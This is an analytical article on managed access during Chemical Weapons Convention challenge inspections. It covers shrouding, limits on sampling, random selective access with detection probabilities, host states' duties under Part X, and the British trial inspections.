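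Part X says that the two sides "shall negotiate" but not what happens if they fail to agree. The American reading resolves this in the host's favour, which suits a country with many secret sites. The host must still try to answer the suspicion by other means and allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitution, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a breach. According to the US government, a state needs a legitimate reason for a restriction but does not have to give it. Inspectors therefore often cannot tell whether a locked room contains legitimate secret equipment, such as a radar, or evidence of a breach.

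Paragraph 48 lists measures that the inspected state may take. The US government describes them as examples that the negotiators considered normal and reasonable, so a state may use others. It also notes that the Convention does not define "sensitive installation", which lets a state interpret the term broadly. One listed measure is random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a share of the buildings or rooms but choose which ones. The measures matter most at undeclared sites, because at a declared plant covered by a facility agreement with the OPCW, the inspectors have unimpeded access within the agreement's limits.

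### Papers and computers

Staff may remove sensitive papers, such as war plans, price lists and chemical recipes, from offices. Cooper suggests locking them in safes. Inspectors still see the office and can ask about the work done there, but they cannot know what was removed. A violator could hide the production records of a nerve agent in the same way. That would be a serious loss, since inspectors, in Tucker's view, are more likely to find records that do not fit a plant's stated purpose than filled munitions.

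Ordinary business records can make up for some of this. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide to inspections for industry, explains that inspectors on routine visits compare a plant's production with its purchases, sales, imports, exports and waste to see whether the quantities add up. During a challenge inspection, a company could lock away its recipe and, if the inspected state agreed, still show how many tons of each raw material came in and where the product went. Forging such records is harder than hiding a recipe, because the false figures have to agree with one another and with the suppliers' invoices.

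The host may also log off computers and turn off "data indicating devices", such as gauges and status displays. In a command center this hides the position of forces, and in a chemical plant it hides the temperatures and pressures of a company's reactions. The inspectors can still see the reactor, follow its pipes and look for precautions that the stated product would not require. According to the UK guide, inspectors on routine visits commonly ask about detectors, air filters and the medicines kept in the first-aid room.

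In a plant that secretly makes chemical weapons, temperature and pressure readings might show that the reactor is not making the product its operators claim. Switching off the screens to protect a confidential recipe would then also hide the breach. The inspectors could ask for a single reading, or ask staff to run the equipment while they watch, but the inspected state may refuse both requests.

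### Covers, and what their size can prove

Shrouding means covering equipment, displays or stores to hide sensitive features, such as the shape of a warhead, the markings on a crate or the front of an electronic unit. Inspectors can still see where the object is, roughly how big it is and what it is attached to. The inspected state could misuse a cover, most obviously by hiding a chemical shell under it.

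Cooper describes a British rehearsal at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside the bunkers while the hosts went in to cover the sensitive features. The hosts submitted to checks on their way in and out to show that they were removing nothing. These checks would have caught someone carrying a shell out of a bunker, but not someone moving it under a cover inside.

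At another British site, where staff made parts for nuclear weapons, the two sides could rely on size because each covered object or area was, in Cooper's words, "considered too small to contain material relevant to the CWC". Neither Cooper nor Part X gives a size below which an object is harmless, so inspectors have to work it out from what they are looking for.

Suppose a state is accused of keeping 155-millimeter chemical artillery shells in an aircraft hangar. The inspectors find a covered box on a workbench, 40 centimeters long, 30 wide and 10 deep. A 155-millimeter shell is 15.5 centimeters across, so it cannot fit into the box at any angle. The inspectors do not need to see under the cover, because a cover cannot make an object look smaller than it is. They only have to check that the object does not extend down through the bench or back into the wall.

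If the accusation concerned a secret laboratory, the same measurements would not rule out nerve agent in the box. The box has a volume of 12 liters, and nerve agents are about as dense as water, so it could hold roughly 12 kilograms. Inspectors can use a container's size to rule out a munition of known dimensions much more easily than a quantity of poison.

A covered pod, three meters long and half a meter across, hangs under the wing of an aircraft in the same hangar. Its volume is nearly 600 liters, enough for several shells, a bomb or a spray tank, so its size doesn't rule out a chemical weapon. The host would have to lift part of the cover or show in some other way what the pod is. Showing that it is empty would rule out shells but might not settle a wider suspicion, because the Convention also bans empty spray tanks designed specifically to spread poison.

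What the host covers affects how much the inspectors can conclude. A sheet over the whole aircraft could hide shells in the weapons bay. If the host covers only a secret antenna and the edge of an air intake, the inspectors can look into the bay, and the remaining covers may be too small to hide a shell. Cooper recommends that a state decide in advance on the "irreducible minimum" of a missile, an aircraft or a room that it needs to hide.

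### Limits on the analysis of samples

Under paragraph 48, the inspected state may limit sample analysis to showing whether a sample contains chemicals on the Convention's three lists, called Schedules, or the substances they break down into. This addresses the American worry about air samples taken near stealth aircraft. Inspectors can use an instrument that reports only the presence or absence of these chemicals, so that the sample's other ingredients stay hidden. The limit also protects a chemical company's process from disclosure.

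If the suspicion concerns a listed nerve agent such as sarin, the inspectors lose little, because the test still covers the agent and its residues. A positive result may need some explanation, because the UK guide notes that industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, so finding one at a factory does not prove a breach.

The restriction does more harm when the suspected weapon is not on the lists. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the three lists, so a restricted test would find nothing at a workshop where a government was filling bombs with it. Before 2020, the test would not have been designed to find the Novichok nerve agents either. Their addition to Schedule 1 took effect that year, two years after one of them was used to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

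A violator with an unlisted agent would therefore have good reason to insist on the restriction, and could present this as ordinary commercial caution. The inspectors' best course is to negotiate a test that covers what they suspect, for instance one that also reports chlorine, but Part X does not entitle them to this wider test inside the perimeter.

### Limits on who sees the site

In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors, rather than the whole team, to part of a site. Fewer inspectors then see a secret, and the one who would understand it best may be kept out. At the British nuclear weapons site, the hosts might have preferred to admit a chemist and leave the team's nuclear scientist outside. Part X does not specify which side chooses the inspectors.

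An inspector who goes in alone may see as much as the whole team would have, but has no colleague to confirm an observation or notice what he or she missed. A violator could press for an inspector who lacks the relevant expertise, then use up the time with a long tour. One person also needs longer than a group to search a building, and the team has only 84 hours for the whole site.

The Director-General must keep the whole team small, but this rule is flexible. According to the UK guide, a routine visit usually involves two to four inspectors, while the fictional inspection of Erehwon involved 30. The ban on nationals of the requesting and inspected states also allows citizens of the requesting state's close allies to serve on the team.

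The US government notes that an inspected state cannot have an inspector removed once it has received notice of a challenge inspection. It has to object earlier, when the Technical Secretariat proposes inspectors for the list from which the Director-General later picks the team. This prevents a state from delaying an inspection by disputing who is on the team, but it requires governments to decide which inspectors to object to long before they know of any accusation.

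Because the inspected state decides what the observer sees, it may let the inspection team into a room and keep the observer outside. The team must still keep the observer informed throughout about the conduct of the inspection and its findings, and the inspected state must provide the means to communicate with the observer's government. Keeping the observer out can therefore hide what a missile looks like, but it should not stop the requesting state from learning that the inspectors found nerve agent beside it.

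Excluding the observer can also weaken the inspection. The observer may be the only person at the site who knows of intelligence the requesting state left out of its request. An observer who has studied satellite images of a building might recognize a blocked doorway that the inspectors would walk past. The host can keep the observer from seeing the doorway, but the observer can still recommend that the inspectors look there.

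The inspected state also does not fully control the first written account of the inspection. The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its usual place of work, and the requesting state receives it before the inspected state can review it for secrets. The Secretariat is responsible for protecting any sensitive information in the report. The inspected state can ask for changes only when it sees the draft final report.

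### How hosts prepare

Cooper thought that a state could offer generous access only if it had planned for each sensitive site in advance. The national authorities and local staff should agree on an opening offer, several fallback positions and a limit they will not exceed. The opening offer can be quite restrictive and may be enough. If not, the hosts allow more access in steps. The inspectors' instructions similarly require them to start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and go further only as necessary.

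Cooper also argued that hosts benefit from being helpful, because inspectors who get convincing answers will finish sooner and so are likely to learn less about the site's secrets. He advised hosts to control conversation carefully, since an escort who explains too much can reveal what a cover is hiding, and he thought people easily overlooked this precaution.

The US Department of the Navy (2018) has turned similar advice into orders for its bases, ships, submarines and aircraft. Its commanders must use managed access with both inspectors and observers. They may cover equipment, secure papers and computers, and control the inspectors' route and the timing of their visit. A "Tiger Team" travels to the site to help the local staff, and another team supports the negotiations at the point of entry. The Navy also provides for exercises, which its treaty office must begin to coordinate at least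 three months ahead, much more warning than a real inspection would give the site.

Some limits are fixed before negotiation starts. The US Navy forbids commanders to give inspectors access to certain categories of nuclear information, which rules out entry to the spaces that house a ship's nuclear propulsion. If another state suspected that such a space contained chemical weapons, American negotiators would have to offer evidence from outside it.

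The Navy also says that ships and aircraft will not normally have to stay past their scheduled departure for an inspection. This protects military operations but weakens the Navy's plans to demonstrate compliance. Inspectors cannot check a ship's holds after it sails, and a foreign government may not believe that the timing was a coincidence.

Private companies rely on their governments for much of this preparation. The US Defense Department's On-Site Inspection Agency made a training film for facility managers, *Managed Access Under the CWC* (1998). When the Commerce Department asks an American company to consent to a challenge inspection, it also asks whether the company would like help preparing, free of charge where available, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. If the company refuses and the government obtains a warrant, the warrant's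 terms may affect how the inspection proceeds.

British officials advise companies to appoint a liaison officer, prepare a thorough briefing and identify confidential information that has no bearing on the inspection. On routine visits, two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defense laboratory at Porton Down usually escort the inspectors. Before the visit ends, the officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent.

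The UK guide recommends using covers and other restrictions "sparingly", only where a company needs them to protect a real secret. It warns that routine use will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more requests for information.

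## Letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms

During a two-year program of six practice inspections at government sites, British officials devised random selective access, in which inspectors choose which buildings or rooms to enter, up to a fixed share. The minister Archie Hamilton described the program to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cooper recalls that in the early rehearsals the inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". If they got into a building and found it empty, they usually became more suspicious and demanded more access, perhaps because the hosts' resistance had looked like stalling.

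### The bunkers and the forty zones

At the air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors enter any 20% of the bunkers visible in a high-security area, rather than bargaining over each one. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. Staff covered the sensitive features before the inspectors entered, and submitted to checks at the door. The inspectors did not yet have portable instruments for examining a munition without opening it. Cooper thought these would have made it simple to show that the payloads were not chemical.

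Cooper saw several advantages in the offer. It gave the inspectors the initiative, since they no longer had to ask for each door to be opened. It also kept them from learning how much the whole store could hold and what was in it that day. He also argued that, because the hosts could not have predicted the inspectors' choice, the sample showed them that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons.

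A sample still reveals something about the whole. Suppose that a store has 40 bunkers and the inspectors find nuclear weapons in four of the eight they enter. Their best guess is that 20 bunkers contain them, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 8 to 32. The small sample protects the host's secret, but it also limits what the inspectors can learn about chemical weapons.

The British used the method again at the site where staff designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, not all of which followed the internal walls. They refused unrestricted access but let the inspectors choose up to 20% of the zones, or about eight, to enter. Staff covered many objects in these zones too. The hosts marked out sub-zones within some of the most sensitive zones and again let the inspectors choose a percentage of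 them. Cooper concluded that the free choice "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of anything related to chemical weapons in any of the zones.

The negotiators later put the method into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the host offer a percentage or a fixed number of buildings or rooms. If both sides agree, the inspectors can also use the method at the gates, for example to choose which departing trucks to examine.

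### The chance of finding something

The strength of Cooper's conclusion depends on how many zones contain something forbidden. If a building has N zones, M of them contain a forbidden item and the inspectors enter n, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible selection, and the numerator counts those that miss all the forbidden items. If the inspectors choose eight of 40 zones, there are 76,904,685 possible selections. If only one zone contains an item, 61,523,748 of them, or exactly 80%, miss it.

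The table gives the results for a sample of eight zones out of 40. The last column is for the case where the hosts divide every chosen zone into sub-zones and let the inspectors see 20% of them, and where each forbidden item sits in a single sub-zone.

| Zones containing a forbidden item | Chance of finding at least one | Chance with sub-zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 36% | 8% |
| 5 | 69% | 19% |
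| 10 | 92% | 34% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 57% |

The 4% is the 20% chance of choosing the right zone multiplied by the 20% chance of then choosing the right sub-zone. Cooper's hosts used sub-zones only in some very sensitive areas, so in most of their building the chance would have been 20%. But a cheating host who could decide where to draw sub-zones would draw them around the forbidden item.

Inspectors in other fields often use a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of the population that breaks the rules. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from FSIS, the American food safety inspectorate, uses it. The formula works well for large populations, but in a building with 40 zones it gives slightly low results, such as 66% instead of 69% for five forbidden zones, because it allows the same zone to be chosen twice.

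The inspectors would have to enter 38 of the 40 zones to have a 95% chance of finding a single forbidden one. If there were five forbidden zones, they would need to enter 18. A host with real secrets in the building would be unlikely to accept either number.

### What a clean sample proves

These numbers do not support Cooper's claim when the violation is small. Suppose the inspectors start out believing there is a 50% chance that one of the building's 40 zones contains an illegal laboratory and a 50% chance that none does. If they enter eight zones and find nothing, the probability that the laboratory exists falls only to 44%. If they had instead suspected a stock spread over 20 zones, the same result would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 0.2%.

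Cooper's argument depends on the host being unable to predict which rooms the inspectors will choose. That makes the offer risky for a guilty host, who would hesitate to make it, so inspectors may reasonably find it somewhat reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on what else the host could do. Tucker's workshop expected a violator to keep inspectors out of any building that contained filled munitions, because refusing would do less political damage than exposure. Random selective access would let a government that has hidden one item appear cooperative and still escape detection four times out of five.

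The method may do more to deter a government that has not yet decided to cheat. Even a 20% chance that foreign inspectors will enter a nerve agent laboratory could be too great a risk for a government that fears sanctions or disgrace. Similarly, participants in the workshop thought that if the chief purpose of challenge inspections is to deter, it may not matter that a particular inspection fails to find conclusive proof.

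But the inspectors have a 20% chance only if a state has requested an inspection of the right site. If a government put the chance of such a request at 10%, it would estimate its chance of discovery this way at 2%, or 0.4% with sub-zones. Three inspections, each with a fresh choice of eight zones, would have a 49% chance of finding a single item that stayed in the building. Since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, a government planning a small program has little reason to expect three.

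### How much room a stockpile needs

A better defense of the method is that a stock large enough to matter in a war cannot fit into one room. In the American debate on ratification, opponents wanted the United States to stay out until the president could certify high confidence in detecting a single metric ton of illegal agent within a year. According to the Congressional Record (1997), a senator replied that nobody could ever meet this standard and that a determined country could probably hide a small program, but that detecting a militarily significant capability mattered more. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without altering the course of their war, and Defense Department studies found that it would take several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American military logistics.

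The former American stock at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky gives an idea of the space this takes. It contained more than 523 US tons of agent (U.S. Army, *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview*, 2026) in over 101,000 munitions (Messinger, *Preparing for chemical weapons destruction*, 2019). *Monitors Detect Vapor Leaks in Two Chemical Weapons Igloos* (Sloan, 2009) reported that one bunker contained several thousand shells filled with mustard agent. If each bunker held 4,000 munitions, the whole stock would fill about 25 bunkers. In a store of 40 bunkers, inspectors who chose eight would be virtually certain to open at least one that contained munitions.

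By the same figures, this defense works less well when a stock fits in one or two bunkers. At Blue Grass, 4,000 munitions held about 20 tons of agent on average. That much would fit in one bunker, which the inspectors would have a 20% chance of choosing. Forty tons would fit in two, and the inspectors would have a 36% chance of choosing at least one of them. In tanks, 20 tons of nerve agent would take up about 18 cubic meters, the volume of a small room.

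Such a stock could kill a great many people, even if it might not decide a war between large armies. General John Shalikashvili, then the most senior American officer, testified that even one ton might have a real political impact, especially in a terrorist attack on unprotected people. He declined to name a militarily significant amount because it depends on the target, the weather, the terrain and the weapons used. The Convention does not allow a state to keep chemical weapons in any quantity.

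Random selective access is therefore much better suited to the bunkers than to the components building. A store might contain a large hidden stock, which would fill many bunkers. In a building used for research and small-scale production, another state would more plausibly suspect a laboratory, which may occupy only one or two zones.

### Conditions for the odds to hold

The odds in the table hold only if the host cannot predict the choice. Inspectors who are free to choose any room may still be predictable, for instance if they always pick the largest or most ventilated ones. They could avoid this by drawing lots, which would give a single forbidden zone a 20% chance of selection wherever the host had put it.

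However, random selection makes no use of what the inspectors know. In Tucker's fictional inspection, Erehwon lets the team into five randomly selected rooms out of the 15 in a government research laboratory. If one room contains the evidence, the inspectors have a one-in-three chance of finding it. Some participants thought the team should not have accepted this. In their view, random selection works best where the spaces look identical from outside and serve the same purpose, as bunkers do. The inspectors then have no better way to choose. These participants also saw a role for random selection in nuclear weapons plants, where full access would reveal too much about how the weapons are made.

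Several participants argued that the team should have walked through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing its five rooms. If the walk had allowed the inspectors to rule out eight rooms correctly, their chance of choosing the room with the evidence would have risen from 33% to 71%. But a host who expected a walk-through could put the evidence in a dull-looking storeroom, and some hosts could not allow a walk-through. At the British components building, looking through every door might have revealed what the hosts had drawn the zones to protect.

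Sampling works only if nothing forbidden is moved after the inspectors choose. The wait while staff cover sensitive objects is a weak point, because the hosts know which bunkers the inspectors will enter and have people inside them. A large stock would be hard to remove in that time. Messinger describes how about 20 people emptied a bunker at Blue Grass. They tested the air, set up a decontamination station, strapped the munitions to pallets and lifted them by forklift into a sealed container. Hosts trying to cheat quickly could skip the precautions but would still need the forklift, whereas one person could carry a vial out of a laboratory in a pocket. Part X exempts people leaving the site from inspection, and inspectors would need the host's agreement to check staff at a bunker door as the British did.

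In 1962, an American government panel met the same difficulty on a much larger scale when it studied a plan to divide a country into zones and inspect one at a time. According to the State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, watching every zone boundary would have taken too many inspectors. The panel suggested sealing only the chosen zone and halting traffic out of it for a few hours while aircraft checked that nothing moved. Inside a building, a few inspectors in the corridors could do this job if the host allowed them there.

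The host can also move forbidden items before the inspectors choose which rooms to see. Gathering the items from five zones into one would cut the chance of discovery from 69% to 20%, and the host may have five days to do it. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) treated the problem as a game between two opponents because the inspected state might tamper with whatever the inspectors were going to sample. Since the host partly decides how many forbidden zones there are, inspectors would be unwise to assume that the number is large.

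The host also must not use zone boundaries to hide anything. The 1962 panel worried about "gerrymandering", the drawing of zones to suit the inspected side. Suppose an illegal laboratory occupies five adjoining rooms in the components building. If each room is a zone, the inspectors have a 69% chance of entering at least one of the five. If the host combines them into a single zone, the building has 36 zones, the inspectors may enter seven, and their chance falls to 19%. The host could also leave a cupboard or the space above a ceiling out of every zone. Where the two sides have agreed on a number of rooms rather than a percentage, adding corridors and washrooms to the list would further reduce the inspectors' chance of entering the laboratory.

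Inspectors could guard against some of this by comparing the zone map with the building's outside measurements and by asking for zones of similar size before they choose. They could still miss a forbidden object under a cover in a zone they entered, which would lower all the odds in the table. In the British building, at least 32 of the 40 zones would have stayed closed. Part X requires the host to make every reasonable effort to show that the closed zones are also unrelated to the suspected breach.

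## What the inspected state owes when it withholds access

In Tucker's fictional inspection, the team is leaving Erehwon's research laboratory when its leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway. The leader asks to see it, but the escorts refuse, saying the inspectors have already visited their five randomly chosen rooms.

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to close a room to inspectors. The state must then help them find out in some other way whether the room is connected to the suspicion that prompted the inspection.

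### The duties that come with a closed door

Under paragraph 38, the inspected state must provide access within the perimeter, but the two sides negotiate how much of each place the inspectors see. The US government concludes that a state can keep them out of a building altogether. But paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, and complete exclusion will rarely meet that standard. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that, judging by the British trial inspections, hosts can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The US government also says that a state cannot offer a flight over the site in place of entry on the ground.

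Under paragraph 42, a state that still withholds access must make every reasonable effort to provide "alternative means to clarify" the concern behind the inspection. On the last day in Erehwon, officials refuse to let the inspectors sample some drums that seem to contain chemical waste. They offer effluent from the site's waste-treatment plant instead, and the inspectors find no Schedule 1 chemicals in it. The effluent is a poor substitute because the plant also treats waste from other chemical works in the area, and the contents of the drums may never have passed through it.

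Erehwon could have offered something better, such as letting the inspectors examine the closed container from outside with instruments, as the Director-General had told them to do if they could not get samples. Erehwon also insisted on "blinding" software, which hides part of the analysis to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the chemist can tell only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, not which one it is or whether the machine is working properly. Tucker recommends that inspectors offer instead to do the whole analysis in front of the host's officials.

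Paragraph 49 requires the state to make every reasonable effort to show that each object, building, container or vehicle it has covered or closed is not being used for the purposes described in the inspection request. The state could show that a site makes fertilizer, for instance, and still owe the inspectors an explanation of one covered tank. Methods in paragraph 50 include lifting part of a cover, at the state's discretion, and letting inspectors look into a room from the entrance. Tucker suggests that at a pilot plant, where a company tests a new process on a small scale, one inspector might walk through while the rest of the team waits at the door.

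Suppose the covered pod under an aircraft's wing is a reconnaissance camera. The host could lift the front of the cover to show the lens window. If the size of the lens is secret, the host could instead open a panel at the back to show electronics where a spray tank would hold liquid.

The US government points out that "every reasonable effort" is not an absolute duty to prove compliance. A state can meet its obligation even if its best efforts convince nobody. But a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is probably not enough, because Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), requires a state that proposes an alternative to full access to consult the inspectors and try to agree with them on how to establish the facts.

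### Constitutional rights and national security

Paragraph 41 allows two reasons for giving less than full access. The state may take into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures, and it may take measures "necessary to protect national security". According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, a state cannot rightfully refuse an inspection, but limited exceptions may narrow its scope.

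The United States is the main user of the constitutional exception. If the owner of an American plant refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The federal statute, as reproduced by Justia, requires officials to show, among other things, that the owner must report data on the site and that the site is subject to routine inspection. An undeclared warehouse meets neither condition. A challenge inspection would require the criminal warrant that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes, which the Fourth Amendment allows only with probable cause.

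The Convention sets no such standard of evidence. A requesting state needs only a concern, and it may withhold its best intelligence. A request could therefore be valid under the Convention but give an American judge too little evidence to justify a warrant, or enough to justify one for only part of the site. The US government says that it would not be in breach if a court limited the inspection in this way, but accepts that any restriction triggers the duty in paragraph 42. Walker's advice to hosts suggests that the government could meet this duty without the owner's help by using paperwork that domestic law already requires. Waste permits and safety filings, for example, might show what a plant handles.

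The security exception is much broader, because Part X does not define national security or specify who decides which measures are necessary. But it places the right to take them "under managed access", which the US government interprets as the negotiations and protective measures in paragraphs 47 and 48. A state that cites national security therefore still has the duty to offer alternatives.

Neither exception may be used "to conceal evasion" of the state's obligations. A government that keeps inspectors out of a nerve agent laboratory by claiming it is a radar workshop commits a second breach, but the inspectors would have to see inside the laboratory to know that.

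### What the inspectors must leave alone

The inspectors have duties too. They may not seek or record clearly unrelated information. Paragraph 44 also limits them to the methods they need to gather enough relevant facts, and forbids them to keep material that later turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state can ask them to record an unrelated fact, and might do so if the fact explains something odd, such as a tank of rocket fuel at a site with no declared rockets.

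Paragraph 45 requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable. At a suspect storeroom, they might first ask to see the stock records, then to look in from the door, and only then to take a sample.

The inspectors can lose the sample because of this sequence. In Tucker's account, analysts can have results before the team leaves if the inspectors collect samples at least 48 hours before the end. In an 84-hour inspection, that leaves the first 36 hours for sampling. After that, the inspectors may need more time, which only the host can grant, or a laboratory elsewhere. A host can use up those 36 hours discussing records and doorways while appearing cooperative. Paragraph 45 lets the inspectors judge which methods are acceptable, so they can ask for urgent samples at the start, though the host can refuse.

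### The argument that a violator can always refuse

Critics can turn these rules into an argument that managed access contains a fatal loophole:

1. The inspected state decides what is sensitive, and on the American reading it need not explain why.
2. Nobody at the site can overrule it.
3. A state with illegal weapons can therefore keep them in a place that it calls sensitive.
4. It will refuse to open that place, because a refusal does less political damage than discovery.

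It follows that a competent violator will always refuse, and that the inspectors will never catch one in the act.

The second premise is open to a legal objection. Tucker writes that a state can use a managed access technique only if the inspectors agree to it, whereas under the American reading the state makes the final decision. If Tucker is right, a state that closes a room without the inspectors' consent is breaking the rules of the negotiation. The room stays closed under either reading, though, because the inspectors cannot force their way in.

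The third premise is weaker than it looks. A government can plausibly call a defense laboratory secret, but it would struggle to say the same of a fertilizer warehouse or a locomotive repair shop. A violator that plans ahead will therefore put its weapons on a military base, while one that has used an ordinary factory may have no good excuse for withholding access. Even when a room is closed to them, the inspectors still have evidence from their samples outside the perimeter and their checks at the gates.

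Tucker's experts accepted the fourth premise. They thought a challenge inspection could realistically find at most a "whiff of cordite", and advised the requesting state to say from the start that it aimed to clarify a concern, not to catch a violator in the act. Whether refusing access really harms the inspected state less than granting it depends on what happens after the inspectors leave.

### What the report records and what the Council can do

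A state that withholds access can expect the inspectors' final report to record it. Article IX requires the report to assess "the degree and nature of access and cooperation" that the inspectors received, and under Part X the inspectors must also state how far this enabled them to carry out their mandate. The inspected state sees a draft within 20 days of the inspection's end, and the team submits the final version within 30. The state can ask the Technical Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and the Secretariat should agree "wherever possible". Such a request might remove a description of the equipment in a room, but it could hardly remove the fact that the room was closed, because Article IX requires the report to assess access.

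The Director-General sends the report to every member state and later adds the assessments of the requesting and inspected states. Tucker expected a report of a few hundred pages, with a detailed chronology of the access given. But the details of the suspected breach go into an appendix that stays with the Secretariat, so most governments would have to judge a refusal from a general summary.

The OPCW's reports from Syria show how little such a summary can contain. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Executive Council in 2016 ordered twice-yearly inspections of Barzah, a research center near Damascus, with unfettered access to every building and room. After the first visit, in early 2017, the Director-General reported that the inspectors had not inspected all areas, but did not explain why. These were not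 challenge inspections, so Article IX did not require an assessment of access. By November 2017 the inspectors had visited again and reported no violations of the Convention. The United States, Britain and France bombed the center five months later.

Article IX requires the Council to review the final report as soon as it arrives. If the Council concludes that further action may be necessary, it must take "appropriate measures" to redress the situation and ensure compliance, and it can make recommendations to the Conference of the States Parties. Possible penalties include suspending some of the state's rights under the Convention and recommending sanctions (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, 1996). UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that grave cases can also go to the UN Security Council or General Assembly, and that the OPCW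 has dealt with many lesser failures through informal clarification and technical help.

Once the report arrives, action against the inspected state requires the votes of 28 members, so 14 can block it by abstaining or voting against it. Stopping the inspection would have required 31 votes. Article IX also gives the inspected state the right to take part in the review.

The Convention does not treat a refusal of access as evidence of guilt in itself, though Britain's 1984 proposal would have done so in some circumstances. The Executive Council would have to decide what the refusal meant, and its members could disagree in good faith.

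The Council has acted against a member when it had firmer evidence. In July 2020 it considered a finding by OPCW investigators of reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) calls this the Secretariat's first formal charge against a member state. According to HSToday, the Council adopted a decision by vote, reasoning that a state which had used such weapons could not have declared and destroyed them all. The Council thus inferred a hidden stock that no inspector had seen, but it did so from an attack with victims and physical evidence, a much stronger basis than a refusal to open a room.

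A state that refuses access can also accuse the requesting state of abuse. When the Council meets on Erehwon, the country's deputy foreign minister argues that the request was frivolous and abusive because the inspectors found no credible evidence. He demands that the United States pay his government's expenses and lost profits, plus punitive damages. The argument is bad, since his own officials closed the hallway and refused the drum samples. The Council could at most charge the United States some of the inspection's cost, and Tucker adds that a finding of abuse would take a two-thirds vote. Still, a government that expects such accusations may hesitate to request an inspection.

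### Two states refuse the same room

Suppose two countries are each accused of making nerve agent in a locked room of a defense laboratory. One is using the room to research a radar-absorbing coating, and the other is making nerve agent. If both governments refuse entry and give no reason beyond national security, the inspectors will report the same thing about each.

How much a refusal should raise other governments' suspicion depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose they initially put the chance of a violation at 50%, and a violator would certainly refuse. If a share r of innocent states would also refuse, the chance that a refusing state is guilty is 1/(1 + r).

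The inspectors then ask for a wipe from the room's exhaust duct. Suppose that, among states that have closed the room, 80% of innocent ones would allow this and the wipe would be clean. Suppose also that 10% of violators could produce a clean wipe, perhaps because they had replaced the duct. The rest of both groups refuse. These invented figures show how the two answers combine.

| Innocent states that would refuse the room | Chance of guilt after the refusal | If the state also refuses the wipe | If the wipe is clean |
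|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 53% | 83% | 12% |

Closing such a room is strong evidence of a violation if few innocent states would do it. If nearly all of them would, the refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 50% to 53%, and a violator can refuse without standing out. Governments that claim broad rights to restrict access, as the United States does, therefore make it easier for guilty states to refuse. Wounded pride has a similar effect. Greengarden warns that a state that has complied with the Convention may be so offended by the accusation that it makes the negotiations as difficult as possible.

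The second request does much more than the first to help inspectors tell the two countries apart, because the wipe is a small burden on the innocent one and could expose the guilty one. Offering purchase records would help less, since a violator can prepare false records in advance. The innocent government therefore has good reason to volunteer the tests that a violator would fear most, and the inspectors have good reason to ask for them early.

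To protect its radar coating, the first government would probably insist that inspectors test the wipe only for listed chemicals. The second government could also pass that test if it were making an unlisted agent. If the inspectors asked for a broader analysis, both governments might refuse. The inspectors' reports on the two countries would then be identical again, and other governments would have to rely on whatever had led the requesting state to suspect that room.

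## Trial inspections before the treaty was signed

Much of the practical advice on managed access comes from trial inspections that governments held at their own sites while they were still negotiating the treaty. On 15 June 1989 the British minister William Waldegrave presented a paper in Geneva on trial inspections at British military sites. A few days later he told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, no other country had done such work before (Hansard, 1989). By the end of summer 1990, six other states had reported their own trials.

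### Six inspections at British government sites

The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office jointly ran the program of six practice inspections. Archie Hamilton, the defence minister, said officials wanted to know whether Britain could show that it was complying with the treaty and still protect its national security, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). They also wanted lessons for the talks in Geneva.

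A trial succeeded only if the host satisfied the inspectors of its innocence while protecting its secrets. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, by granting full access or by refusing it. At least two of the six sites held or made parts of nuclear weapons, which made the trials a severe test of whether a host could protect its secrets. They were a less realistic test of detection, because a government that wanted to make nerve agent would more plausibly use a chemical plant.

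The United Kingdom sent the results to Geneva on 11 July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 25-page analysis that diplomats also knew by its document number, CD/1012. Cooper's article, published in December, explains the practical reasoning behind the British approach.

### Why empty buildings made inspectors more suspicious

Cooper found that British inspectors who had fought for access to a building usually became more suspicious when they found it empty.

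Their reaction was reasonable. Inspectors tend to assume that a host argues hardest over places where it has something to protect. If such a place turns out to be empty, they have to find another explanation for the argument. The staff may have removed something during the talks, or the hosts may have been stalling to keep the team away from another building.

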